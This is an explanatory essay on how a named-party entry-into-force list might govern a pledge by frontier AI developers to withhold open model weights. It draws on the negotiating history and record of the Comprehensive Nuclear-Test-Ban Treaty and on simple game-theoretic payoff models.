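# Entry-into-force lists that name frontier AI developers

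## Participation conditions and open-release restraint

An agreement among rivals has to specify when it takes effect as well as what it forbids. Suppose six companies build the world's most capable AI models, and each would keep the weights of its best model (the trained parameters needed to run a copy) private if the other five did the same. If the agreement binds each company as soon as that company signs, the early signers keep their weights private while the rest go on publishing theirs. If it binds no one until all six have signed, one company that never signs leaves the other five free to publish too.

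Treaty drafters usually handle this problem with a participation condition, a clause that delays an agreement's entry into force until enough parties, or particular parties, have joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has an unusually strict one, which requires forty-four named states to ratify it first. Thirty years after it opened for signature, the treaty is still not in force. A pledge by AI developers could include a similar list that names companies instead of states.

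### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs, which normally shows only that the government supports the text and intends to continue the process of joining. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, such a signature does not establish consent to be bound, but it does oblige the state to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents when it ratifies, usually after the government has won domestic approval and passed any laws the treaty requires. It then gives a document recording its ratification to the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's papers and counts the acceptances.

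Some states sign a treaty but never ratify it. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty, a 2013 agreement on weapons sales between countries, but did not ratify it, and in April 2019 President Trump announced that the country would withdraw. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues counted 33 states that had signed that treaty without ratifying it, though they note that current United Nations records put the figure at 25. They also searched 128 arms control agreements for design features that might explain such gaps between signing and ratifying. They found no statistically significant relationship between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, or the choice between a bilateral and a multilateral treaty. They suspect domestic politics instead. They do not report testing entry-into-force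 clauses, so their result does not show how much a participation condition matters.

A treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, and only once it has entered into force, so a state that has ratified may not yet be bound. The treaty's own text normally sets when this happens. If it doesn't, the default under international law is that the treaty enters into force once every negotiating state has consented. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, records that this default has never applied to any of the more than 500 treaties deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve. Drafters instead write their own condition, and they usually add a waiting period of between thirty days and twelve months so that governments can prepare.

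Only states and international organisations can make treaties, so a pledge among AI developers would be a contract or a public undertaking, and any legal force it had would come from domestic law. An entry-into-force clause would still carry over easily, because it only fixes when obligations begin. Clothing companies have already used one. In March 2012 PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, joined unions and labour rights groups in an agreement on fire safety in Bangladeshi garment factories. The Maquila Solidarity Network's *Agreement opens Bangladeshi factories to safety inspection program* (2012) reported a month later that the agreement would not take effect until three more major buyers signed. Like a state that ratifies a treaty early, PVH had consented but did not yet have any obligations.

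A company has no parliament to consult, so its signature could count as final consent. If the drafters wanted a second step, board approval would be the closest equivalent to ratification. They would also have to decide what signatories owe one another before the pledge takes effect, since the good-faith duty that treaty law places on states would not apply to companies unless the drafters wrote it in. Companies may not comply even after the pledge takes effect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment that found average compliance of 53% with companies' voluntary commitments to the White House.

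A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if specified others do the same, and a participation condition makes precise what those others must do. Developers already talk about conditional action. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic favoured pausing AI development on condition that several well-funded labs "at or near the frontier", in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. That position concerned development, not the publication of weights. It also gave neither the number of labs nor their names, so no observer could identify the day on which the condition was met. A participation condition would have to include a number, names or some other test, and the depositary could then announce the date.

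### A number, a share or a list of names

Drafters have three basic ways to say who must join before an agreement starts:

- A number of parties: the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control took effect ninety days after the fortieth acceptance, whichever states the forty were.
- A share of some total: the terms of reference of the International Copper Study Group required acceptance by states that together accounted for at least 80 percent of trade in copper.
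- A list of names: the test-ban treaty requires ratification by each of the forty-four states in its Annex 2.

A required number of parties is the simplest condition to apply. It can be as low as two, as in a 1956 convention on the abolition of slavery, or as high as sixty, as in the statute of the International Criminal Court. But every party counts equally, so forty states with hardly any tobacco industry could have brought the tobacco convention into force.

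A threshold based on share gives weight to the parties that matter most, but it requires figures that everyone accepts. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, required states representing two thirds of "estimated global consumption" of those chemicals to join before it took effect, but did not define that term. The Secretary-General announced entry into force only after obtaining confirmation, based on information from the parties, that they had passed the threshold.

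A named-party list is a participation condition that requires every party it names to join. It avoids calculating whether a numerical threshold has been met, though whoever chooses the names may still use figures to do so. Drafters can also combine conditions. To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

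Some environmental and disarmament treaties, including the Kyoto Protocol and the test-ban treaty, can enter into force only after particular categories of states have joined. According to the handbook, this requirement brings in from the start the states with a large stake in the subject, the main funders, or those on whom implementation depends, but it normally delays entry into force.

The choice of condition makes a large difference to the six developers. Suppose developers A, B, C and D have accepted the pledge by 1 June, and E and F have not. If the condition is "any four developers", the pledge binds those four from that day, and E and F may publish what they like. The condition could instead require acceptance by developers responsible for 80 percent of all downloads of top-level open models. If A to D together hold 60 percent, E 25 percent and F 15 percent, the pledge has not started.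 It will start if E joins, even if F never does, but F's acceptance alone would bring the total only to 75 percent. If the condition is a list naming all six, the pledge starts only when both E and F have accepted, and until then A can publish its best model without breaking any promise.

A named-party list identifies the developers whose acceptance the others are waiting for, and it exists before anyone has accepted. A list of signatories, by contrast, records who has joined. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), for example, describes how six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a set of voluntary safety commitments at the White House on 29 September 2026. A named-party list also differs from a list of regulated firms, where a legislature or an agency picks the companies and the duties apply whether they agree or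 not. Being named gives a developer no new duty. It may refuse indefinitely, but its refusal changes the position of everyone else.

### Published weights and the fear of going first

The promise concerns open-weight release, which means publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can copy, run and modify it. The term is narrower than "open source", because the developer may keep the training data and training process private. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction. It is a joint work by Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models. The framework covers only open models whose capabilities in risky domains approach or match the current frontier, so as not to burden the rest of the open ecosystem.

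Open-release restraint, a developer's commitment not to publish the weights of its most capable models, is similarly limited because it doesn't cover weaker models. OpenAI could have made such a commitment and still released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, because it kept stronger models closed. Restraint matters most from frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The drafters decide how near to that level a developer must be, and the level keeps rising.

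*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor use, limit how much each user does, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, improve the safeguards or shut the model down. It loses these controls over any copy of the weights that somebody downloads. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms, attach the model to other software and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that there is no way to roll back all the existing copies, and that a developer that publishes a fix cannot make users adopt it. The danger is somewhat narrower for the very largest models, because running and retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced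 actors.

A company that keeps a model closed can still release it openly later, but it cannot undo an open release. The start date of a pledge to refrain from open release is therefore unusually important, because the pledge can only cover models that are still closed when it enters into force. If entry into force is delayed to get one more signature, any model released openly in the meantime will remain available after the last company signs.

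Some oppose the restraint itself. Open weights let outsiders audit a model, let researchers study its internal workings, let hospitals or firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and spread power beyond a few companies. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups signed a letter urging the US government not to crack down on open weights, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). Those three lead in closed models, so they would give up much less by promising to withhold weights than a company whose strategy rests on publishing them. Real developers therefore differ from one another more than the six in the example do.

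Even a developer that would like to withhold its model's weights has reason not to do so alone, because its restraint may do little to limit the open models available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each leading open model by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag behind models that the labs have not released may be longer. If Amazon had kept Ergo's weights private, K3.1 Pro would still have been the strongest model that anyone could download. Without K3.1 Pro, the strongest would have been at least as good as Ergo, and so at most 84 days further behind.

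Meanwhile the company falls behind its competitors. Reflection, an American developer, and Mistral, a French one, had announced scores for new models but had not yet released them when Meta published the weights of a stronger one in October 2026. Lambert, who describes this in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), ranked Meta's model as the best American open model. Less than seven weeks later, Ergo held that place. People who build on open models can switch to the newest release, and a developer that skips a release may not get them back.

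In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 staff at frontier companies describe the same pressure in AI research, where competition pushes each company not to slow down unilaterally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) commits the company to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but treats limits on the rate of progress as something for companies to agree on together, in some forms with government support. For a developer that depends on publishing weights, open-release restraint looks much more like limiting progress than like admitting evaluators.

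A named-party list is one way to make it safe for a company to accept a pledge early, since the company gives up nothing until the others on the list have accepted too. Two claims about such lists need testing. The first is that no key developer can free-ride on the others' restraint by staying outside, because the pledge binds no one until that developer joins. The second is that the list gives every company on it a veto, because any one of them can stop the pledge from ever taking effect by withholding its acceptance, for any reason.

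## The forty-four states of the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides thirty years of evidence on both claims. It prohibits every nuclear explosion, for weapons or any other purpose, and nearly every state supports it. According to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing to run the treaty, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified by July 2026. But the treaty does not yet bind anyone, because nine of the forty-four states in Annex 2 have not ratified it.

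### Article XIV, clause by clause

Under the participation condition in the first paragraph of Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after every state in Annex 2 has deposited its ratification, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature on 24 September 1996 (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). If all nine remaining states deposited their ratifications on 1 January 2027, the ban would take effect on 30 June. For a state that ratified after that date, it would take effect thirty days after the state deposited its ratification.

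Under the treaty's next three paragraphs, a majority of the ratifying states can ask the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, to convene a conference if the treaty has not entered into force after three years. The conference examines how far the requirement has been met and decides by consensus on "measures consistent with international law" that might speed up the missing ratifications. States that have signed but not ratified may attend as observers. The process can repeat at later anniversaries.

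The conference cannot lower the requirement, remove a name or bring the treaty into force only among the states that have ratified it, and a single objection can block any measure. In 1996 India worried that "measures" might mean sanctions. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) reports that Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the negotiations, put on record that the word did not refer to coercive action by the Security Council, and that the article left each state free to decide whether to join. Johnson followed the talks from Geneva for a group of British organisations and had earlier coordinated Greenpeace's work on a test ban.

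The ratifying states cannot change the list either. Article VII allows amendments only after the treaty enters into force, so they cannot use it to change the clause that prevents entry into force. Even after entry into force, one negative vote would defeat an amendment. Article XV rules out reservations to the articles and annexes, so no state can ratify while exempting itself from the condition. Governments that wanted a different condition would have to negotiate a new agreement outside the treaty.

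The list affects only the treaty's entry into force. Once the treaty is in force, Article IX allows any party to withdraw on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Nothing in the article ends the treaty for the others if one of the forty-four leaves.

### How the criteria produced the names

Annex 2 gives a formula as well as the names. A state is on the list if it met three criteria:

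- It was a member of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, on 18 June 1996.
- It formally participated in that body's 1996 session.
- It appeared in one of two tables from the International Atomic Energy Agency: the April 1996 table of power reactors or the December 1995 table of research reactors.

The test-ban treaty can enter into force only after forty-four listed states ratify it. These states belonged to the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, took part in its 1996 session, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of nuclear reactors. An article-by-article analysis from the Federation of American Scientists explains the purpose of these criteria. Several governments insisted that the treaty bind eight states: the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and three "threshold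 states" (India, Pakistan and Israel). Others would not accept a list that looked arbitrary or named only those eight. The criteria satisfied both groups. The date mattered because the Conference had admitted Israel and other new members only the day before. The reactor tables linked the list, if indirectly, to nuclear testing.

The participation criterion avoided a dispute over recognising Yugoslavia. The Conference had kept a seat for the former Yugoslavia but let none of the successor states occupy it, since members disagreed over whether the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia was the same state as the old one. If the list had included Yugoslavia, signing the treaty might have counted as recognising the Federal Republic. No one had participated in Yugoslavia's name in 1996, so the criterion kept it off the list. Johnson adds that the wording excluded Iraq, because the United States did not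 want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by threatening not to ratify. The list still included India, which had already announced that it could not accept the treaty as drafted.

The formula also put three current holdouts, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, on the list because they had reactors and seats in the Conference. They were not among the eight, and in 1996 the Non-Proliferation Treaty already obliged them not to acquire nuclear weapons.

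### The negotiation over entry into force

Formal talks began in January 1994, but for two and a half years the delegations did little on entry into force beyond setting out the options. They disagreed mainly about India, Pakistan and Israel, which had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States wanted to require ratification by at least the five recognised nuclear powers. Russia, the United Kingdom and China insisted on the other three as well. So did France until 1996, when it moved towards the American position. Egypt and other Arab governments wanted to bind Israel, and Pakistan wanted to bind India.

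Each had its own reasons. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Russia wanted to be sure of China, and may have believed that China would not join without India. Johnson reconstructs the British reasoning from remarks by Michael Weston, the British ambassador. If the treaty could not take effect without India, Pakistan could safely sign first, and India would then join because it would hate to be the only one outside. The argument for a named-party list among AI developers is very similar, but in the test-ban treaty's case it failed at the first step. Pakistan voted for the treaty in September 1996 but said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats understood to mean until India signed.

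Other delegations proposed softer formulas:

- Japan suggested 30 ratifications by any states, and Australia and Indonesia suggested 60. A Swedish draft of 1993 had asked for 40, including the five recognised powers.
- The United States suggested that ratification by 95 percent of the states on a list could be enough.
- It also suggested a waiver conference. If the treaty was not in force after two years, the states that had ratified could meet and waive the missing ratifications, provided the five powers had all ratified. Mexico called this "multi-hostage taking", since each of the five would keep a veto.
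- Australia proposed that each ratifying state could waive the condition for itself, as under the treaty that makes Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Critics objected that a ban monitored by a shared global network could not begin one state at a time.
- Austria proposed that the ratifying states could decide together, after two years, to apply the treaty provisionally. The United States replied that a treaty without full legal force could not compel a suspect to admit inspectors.

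In March 1996 the British delegation informally suggested a formula that covered only the eight. India and Israel objected that it singled them out. Israel could accept being on a list of more than forty states with nuclear facilities, but a list of eight would have undermined its policy of neither confirming nor denying that it had nuclear weapons. Japan and South Africa feared that the shorter list would give the three outsiders a status close to that of the recognised powers.

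Ramaker's first full draft, on 28 May, used a different list, the 37 states due to host certain monitoring stations or laboratories. China and Russia had warned him that they would reject any draft without a strict entry-into-force condition. He later described the list as a placeholder, but Russia declared it final and China and Pakistan endorsed it. On 26 June India withdrew its stations from the planned network, ending cooperation that might later have drawn it towards the treaty.

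By then Ramaker had offered a compromise. If the strict condition was still unmet after five years, the treaty would enter into force automatically once 75 states had ratified it, unless one of them asked for a conference. The conference could then decide by a two-thirds majority to bring the treaty into force. A ratifying state that disagreed could defer its own obligations. India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest in the compromise, but China, Russia, Pakistan and the United Kingdom rejected it.

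A late session on 26 June ended the search for a more flexible entry-into-force rule. Weston reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and Arundhati Ghose, the Indian ambassador, answered that India was no longer a colony. The moderator then asked each delegation whether it could accept the strict draft, and only India said no. Johnson believes the others thought they were being asked only whether they had instructions to oppose it. London did not tell Weston to be more flexible until around the end of the month, too late to affect the outcome. On 28 June Ramaker presented the list of forty-four and said that the negotiations were over.

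It is uncertain whether Russia and China would have joined without the strict condition. A former State Department official described a message in which Russia proposed that the five powers conclude the treaty among themselves if the Conference missed its deadline. If the account is accurate, Russia would have accepted a treaty without India, Pakistan and Israel. Few if any negotiators in Geneva knew of the message, and Johnson, who thinks the condition was a mistake, treats the story with caution.

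### India's objection and the vote in New York

India objected separately to the treaty and to being named in it. It argued that a test ban would keep the five nuclear powers permanently ahead unless they also agreed to eliminate their weapons within ten years. Ghose told the Conference on 20 June that India could not accept restraints on its own capability while others kept their arsenals. India's government also faced strong domestic pressure to test. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who became prime minister that May, reportedly authorised nuclear tests at once but lost office after twelve days.

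Ghose said of the list that India would not accept any wording that affected its sovereign right to decide whether to join. Ramaker answered that a listed state had no legal duty to ratify. That was correct, but India expected other governments to blame it if the treaty failed to enter into force, and to pressure it as a result. On 8 August India proposed a simple threshold of 65 ratifications and apparently dropped its demand that entry into force depend on a disarmament timetable. It was therefore prepared, at least on paper, to let the others go ahead without it, but it warned that it would block the treaty if the list still included India.

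George Perkovich, an American analyst of South Asian nuclear politics, had argued for something similar in June, writing that it was "self defeating" to make entry into force depend on India if India was unlikely to join. The American government nevertheless decided in July to support Ramaker's text, because it feared that the treaty would unravel if talks reopened. It then reopened them itself to meet a Chinese demand about inspections. This convinced many in India that only recognised nuclear powers could get changes.

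India blocked adoption of the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus. With Iran's support, India also blocked even a procedural report that omitted the text. On 22 August the Belgian ambassador, during a speech of thanks, asked for the text to become an official Conference document, and the president recorded the decision before anyone objected. Australia then attached the document to a resolution in the UN General Assembly. The resolution had 127 co-sponsors, more than two thirds of the membership, which deterred India from pressing its amendments. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against and five abstentions.

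The treaty's supporters had bypassed India's veto in Geneva by moving to another forum. They could not bypass Article XIV that way, because it was part of the text they were adopting. Ghose told the Assembly that India would never sign the treaty, and that it would never enter into force while it contained that article.

### The record to late 2026

Ratifications came quickly at first. The dates in the CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025) show that 26 of the forty-four had ratified by 5 October 1999. Ten more, including Russia, followed over the next twelve years. Indonesia was the last of these, in February 2012, and brought the total to 36.

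The US Senate, where approval takes a two-thirds majority, rejected the treaty in October 1999, even though Britain, France and Germany had publicly urged it to ratify. Critics concentrated on verification. Johnson finds this surprising, because American negotiators had obtained everything they considered essential on that subject, partly to win over the Senate.

On 2 November 2023 President Putin revoked Russia's ratification, reducing the number of listed states that had ratified from 36 to 35. According to the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026), from a physicians' campaign against nuclear war, Putin presented the revocation as correcting the imbalance left by the American failure to ratify, and said that Russia would not test unless the United States did first. Russia remains a signatory. It could withdraw its ratification at once because the six months' notice in Article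 IX applies only to states that are parties. An agreement that requires acceptance by everyone on a list can therefore lose acceptances while it waits for the remaining ones.

These are the nine missing states and the positions they have taken:

| State | Status | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed 1996 | The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, with verification a main complaint |
| China | Signed 1996 | Affirmed its support for the treaty's purpose in 2025 |
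| Russia | Signed 1996, ratified 2000, withdrew ratification 2023 | Wants to match the United States |
| Egypt | Signed 1996 | Opposed anything in 1996 that might legitimise Israel's nuclear status; affirmed support for the treaty's purpose in 2025 |
| Israel | Signed 1996 | Said during the talks that it needed to be convinced a ban served its security; affirmed support for the treaty's purpose in 2025 |
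| Iran | Signed 1996 | Complained in 1996 of weak disarmament provisions, the use of national intelligence as evidence, and Israel's place in the Middle East group |
| India | Has not signed | Called the treaty unequal in 1996 and objected to the list |
| Pakistan | Has not signed | Said in 1996 that it would wait until its regional situation allowed |
| North Korea | Has not signed | Tested six times between 2006 and 2017 |

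Some of these positions are thirty years old, and a statement of support does not explain why a state has not ratified. But two of the holdouts, Russia and Pakistan, have each clearly tied their position to another holdout's.

The fourteenth conference under Article XIV met in New York on 26 September 2025. CTBTO's *14th Article XIV Conference calls for renewed action* (2025) reports that delegates adopted a final declaration by acclamation, expressing regret at the long stalemate and the withdrawal of one ratification. The draft contained fifteen measures, including regional seminars, a list of volunteer countries, legal assistance and a request that the nine holdouts report voluntarily on their progress. None of the measures penalizes a state for failing to ratify. The draft also lists Egypt and Israel among the states issuing the declaration, although both are among the nine it urges to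 ratify without further delay.

Tonga signed and ratified the treaty in 2026, but it is not on the list. Of the 179 ratifications, 144 come from unlisted states and bring entry into force no closer. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, said in September that progress with the nine listed states that have not ratified had stopped (Arms Control Association, *The CTBT at 30*, 2026). The holdouts also blame each other. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that the Russian authorities blame the United States for the treaty not taking effect. President Trump has accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). He has also threatened to resume American testing, though Kimball said that the administration had taken no active steps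 toward this in 2026 (*The CTBT at 30*).

### What works without entry into force

The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in November 1996, without waiting for the forty-four states to ratify the treaty. It now has more than 300 staff and costs about $140 million a year. Its monitoring system detects explosions through waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and samples the air for radioactive traces. By July 2026, 307 of the 337 planned facilities had been certified. The system detected all six North Korean tests, and its data are also used for tsunami warnings. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring work.

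Before the treaty enters into force, signatories also have a duty not to defeat its purpose. In September 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers stated that a nuclear test would defeat the treaty's purpose, and the Security Council acknowledged their statement in resolution 2310, as the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) recounts. Much of the ban therefore already applies to signatories.

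Since the treaty opened for signature, the only states confirmed to have carried out nuclear tests are the three listed states that never signed: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea from 2006. The treaty does not fully explain this. The United States stopped testing in 1992, before the negotiations began, and states that intend to test have good reason not to sign. Still, no signatory has openly broken the ban in thirty years, even though it has never been in force.

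The moratoria on testing are national policies, and a government can end its own without giving notice. On-site inspections are also unavailable, because each needs at least 30 votes in a 51-member Executive Council, which cannot exist until the treaty takes effect and its parties elect the members.

The gap became important in 2026, when the United States alleged that China had conducted a very low-yield test at Lop Nur, its former test site, in June 2020. In October remarks, also titled *The CTBT at 30*, the Arms Control Association described the seismic data as inconclusive. Monitoring stations may be unable to tell a very small nuclear explosion from a chemical one or an earthquake, and on-site inspectors could help settle the question. For now the alternatives to these inspections are voluntary. In 2023 the head of the US nuclear security agency proposed that the United States, Russia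 and China use radiation detectors to observe one another's permitted experiments.

### How much the clause explains

Nine states have not ratified the treaty, for reasons that lie outside the entry-into-force clause. Under that clause, their absence keeps the treaty from entering into force for the other 179.

Politics probably explains most of the failures to ratify. Andersson Sundén and colleagues searched 128 arms control agreements and found no significant link between treaty design and failures to ratify. They point to the US Senate's two-thirds rule as the highest bar to ratification in any democracy. In China, they see strategic calculation and bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. They also argue that a long wait makes it more likely that a new government will undo the conditions that made signing possible.

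Their evidence is thin, however. The team produced the analysis at a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and measured how intrusive verification was by counting mechanisms, so a satellite and a resident inspector might count equally. The explanation from domestic politics comes from earlier literature and individual cases, not from the 128 agreements.

They did not test entry-into-force clauses, but their measure, the share of signatories that have not ratified, suggests how much Article XIV matters. For the test-ban treaty this is 9 of 188, about 5 percent (six listed states and three others). They report 25 percent for the Arms Trade Treaty, 27 percent for the Outer Space Treaty and 28 percent for the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, all of which are in force. The test-ban treaty has been ratified by a much larger share of its signatories, but it is not in force because it requires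 ratification by particular states.

Today's 179 ratifications can be roughly checked against the formulas of 1996. They would easily satisfy a threshold of 30, 60 or the 65 that India proposed. They would also meet Ramaker's threshold of 75, unless more than a third of the ratifying states voted against going ahead. But the Swedish draft and the American waiver conference would have failed, because the United States, China and Russia are not among the ratifying states. A rule requiring ratification by 95 percent of the forty-four, or 42 states, would also have failed. Removing India, Pakistan and Israel from the list would still have left six holdouts.

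This comparison assumes that states would have behaved the same way under a different clause, and they might not have. China or Russia might have refused to sign. But a treaty already in force might have put more pressure on the Senate. Johnson argues that this happened with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate approved it days before it took effect, when the United States faced exclusion from the convention's governing posts.

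A looser entry-into-force clause would have made the ban legally binding on most of the world, including Britain and France, and allowed inspections on their territory. Inspectors would still have had no right to visit China's test site at Lop Nur until China ratified the treaty.

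## How a list of names stops free-riding

China insisted in 1996 that the test ban should wait for its rival India. A company that publishes its models could object in the same way to any pledge that leaves its closest rival free to go on publishing. The argument that a named-party list removes this objection has four premises:

1. Each developer gains from the others' restraint, whether or not it restrains itself.
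2. Other companies can satisfy a condition based on a number or a share without the developer whose restraint matters most.
3. A list of everyone who matters makes each listed developer decisive, because the pledge starts only if that developer accepts.
4. A decisive developer that prefers restraint by all to restraint by none will accept.

### Six developers under different conditions

Suppose that each of six developers loses 2 in business and influence by restraining itself, and that each act of restraint gives 0.6 to every one of the six, including the developer that makes it. When *k* developers restrain themselves, each of them ends up with 0.6*k* − 2 and each of the others with 0.6*k*. A developer acting alone therefore loses 2 and gains only 0.6, so without a pledge none of them holds back and they all get 0. If all six held back, each would get 1.6, but a developer that defected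 while the other five held back would get 3.0.

Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If each developer looks only to its own payoff, the result of a pledge depends on its participation condition:

| Condition | Developers that join | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0 | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| Any four | 4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 6.4 |
| Any five | 5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
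| All six by name | 6 | 1.6 | n/a | 9.6 |

Under the any-four rule, four developers join and two stay out. Each member gets a payoff of 0.4, and each outsider gets 2.4, six times as much. Neither outsider joins, because its payoff would fall to 1.0 as the fifth member. No member withdraws before the pledge takes effect, because the pledge would then fail and that member would get 0 instead of 0.4.

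If the condition names all six developers, none of them can get 2.4 or 3.0 by staying outside the pledge. When five have accepted, the sixth chooses between 1.6 and 0. When fewer have accepted, a developer loses nothing by accepting. Under the any-four rule, a developer that accepted early might find that the pledge would have started without it. The payoff for refusing is 0 only if the other five then go on publishing, but they could earn 1.0 each by starting without the sixth.

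It does not matter which four of these six developers join because they are identical, but it would matter a great deal if their restraint differed in value. Suppose restraint by developer F is worth 1.8 to everyone, and restraint by each of the other five is worth 0.36, for the same total of 3.6. An any-five rule could then bind the five smaller developers without F, and each of them would give up 2 to gain 1.8. A condition requiring 60 percent of the total benefit would make F indispensable, but F and one other developer could satisfy it while the remaining four stayed out. Only a list naming all six makes every developer necessary for entry into force.

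### When a single release is enough

We have assumed so far that each developer's restraint adds a fixed benefit, but this may not hold for published weights. If any frontier model is good enough for a particular kind of misuse, keeping five models closed gives no protection against it once the sixth developer publishes its weights.

Suppose restraint by all six developers is worth 3.6 to each of them, and restraint by five or fewer is worth nothing. Each developer still gets 1.6 if all hold back. A lone defector now gets 0 instead of 3.0, because its own release destroys the benefit, so it no longer gains by free-riding. But a developer loses 2 if it withholds its weights while any other publishes. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player is willing to cooperate if it can be sure the others will.

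A rule that let any four developers bring the agreement into force would work badly here, because if only four joined, each would lose 2 and gain nothing. Listing all six protects each developer from this, since none has to take on the burden until every listed developer has accepted. If one refused, the other five would drop the agreement, because each would lose 2 by going ahead.

Which version applies depends on how readily a frontier model can be turned to harm. Suppose that each release independently has some probability of giving attackers what they need for a disaster:

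- If the probability is 5 percent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 26 percent when all six publish, 23 percent when five do and 5 percent when one does. Each developer that holds back removes four or five points, much as in the additive example.
- If the probability is 90 percent, disaster is practically certain with six releases and still 90 percent likely with one. Five developers could hold back and lower the risk by only ten points.

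The single-release version therefore fits misuse that any competent frontier model would enable, such as finding exploitable flaws in common software. The additive version fits rare dangerous abilities that appear in one model but not another, and commercial pressure, which grows with each rival that gives its best model away.

In many cases, restraint by some developers can gain time, which is useful if defenders spend it fixing software. Withholding Kimi K3.1 Pro could have gained time, but withholding Amazon's Ergo could not. The value of the delay depends on which developer holds back, and a simple count of signatures doesn't show that.

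### Minimum participation in theory

Economists worked out much of this reasoning for environmental treaties, where a country that cuts its pollution also benefits countries that do not. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses payoffs of the same form as the additive example. In one version of the model, countries first decide whether to join. The members then choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. The number that join is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. For the six developers, that ratio is 2 / 0.6, or about 3.3, so four join.

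If one member left a pledge of four, the remaining three would each lose 0.2 by carrying on, so they would stop. A pledge of four is therefore stable without any special clause. In a pledge of five, any member could leave and count on the other four to continue, so a larger pledge depends on a threat to stop that its members might not want to carry out.

Barrett concludes from this that full participation among many parties holds only when they gain little from it. If each act of restraint were worth 0.38 instead of 0.6, all six developers would join, because five would lose by continuing without the sixth, but each would gain only 0.28. With other numbers, the model can sustain cooperation among 150 countries, but each country gives up 149 and ends up only 1 better off.

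The paper also questions how much participation clauses usually deter free-riding. Most treaties end up with more parties than the clause required, which suggests that the clause usually helps governments coordinate instead. The test-ban treaty is an exception. This difficulty is serious for a list in the additive case, but it hardly arises when a single release is enough, because the remaining developers would then gain nothing by continuing.

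In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice model a negotiation in which countries choose the participation threshold themselves before deciding whether to join. They find that all countries may agree to a number threshold even when some of them plan to free-ride by not signing. The six-developer example shows why. A developer confident of staying outside gets 2.4 under the any-four rule and 3.0 under the any-five rule, but only 1.6 under a full list, so it has reason to support a pledge with a number threshold.

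A developer that does not know whether it will end up inside or outside the agreement should prefer the list, because its average payoff is about 1.6 if all six must join and 1.1 under the any-four rule. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) proves the general result that players vote for the group size with the largest total payoff if they care only about money and think they are as likely as anyone else to be members.

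Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) found that the best ratification threshold changes fairly little with circumstances, and that having many countries may even improve a treaty's prospects.

### What people do in the laboratory

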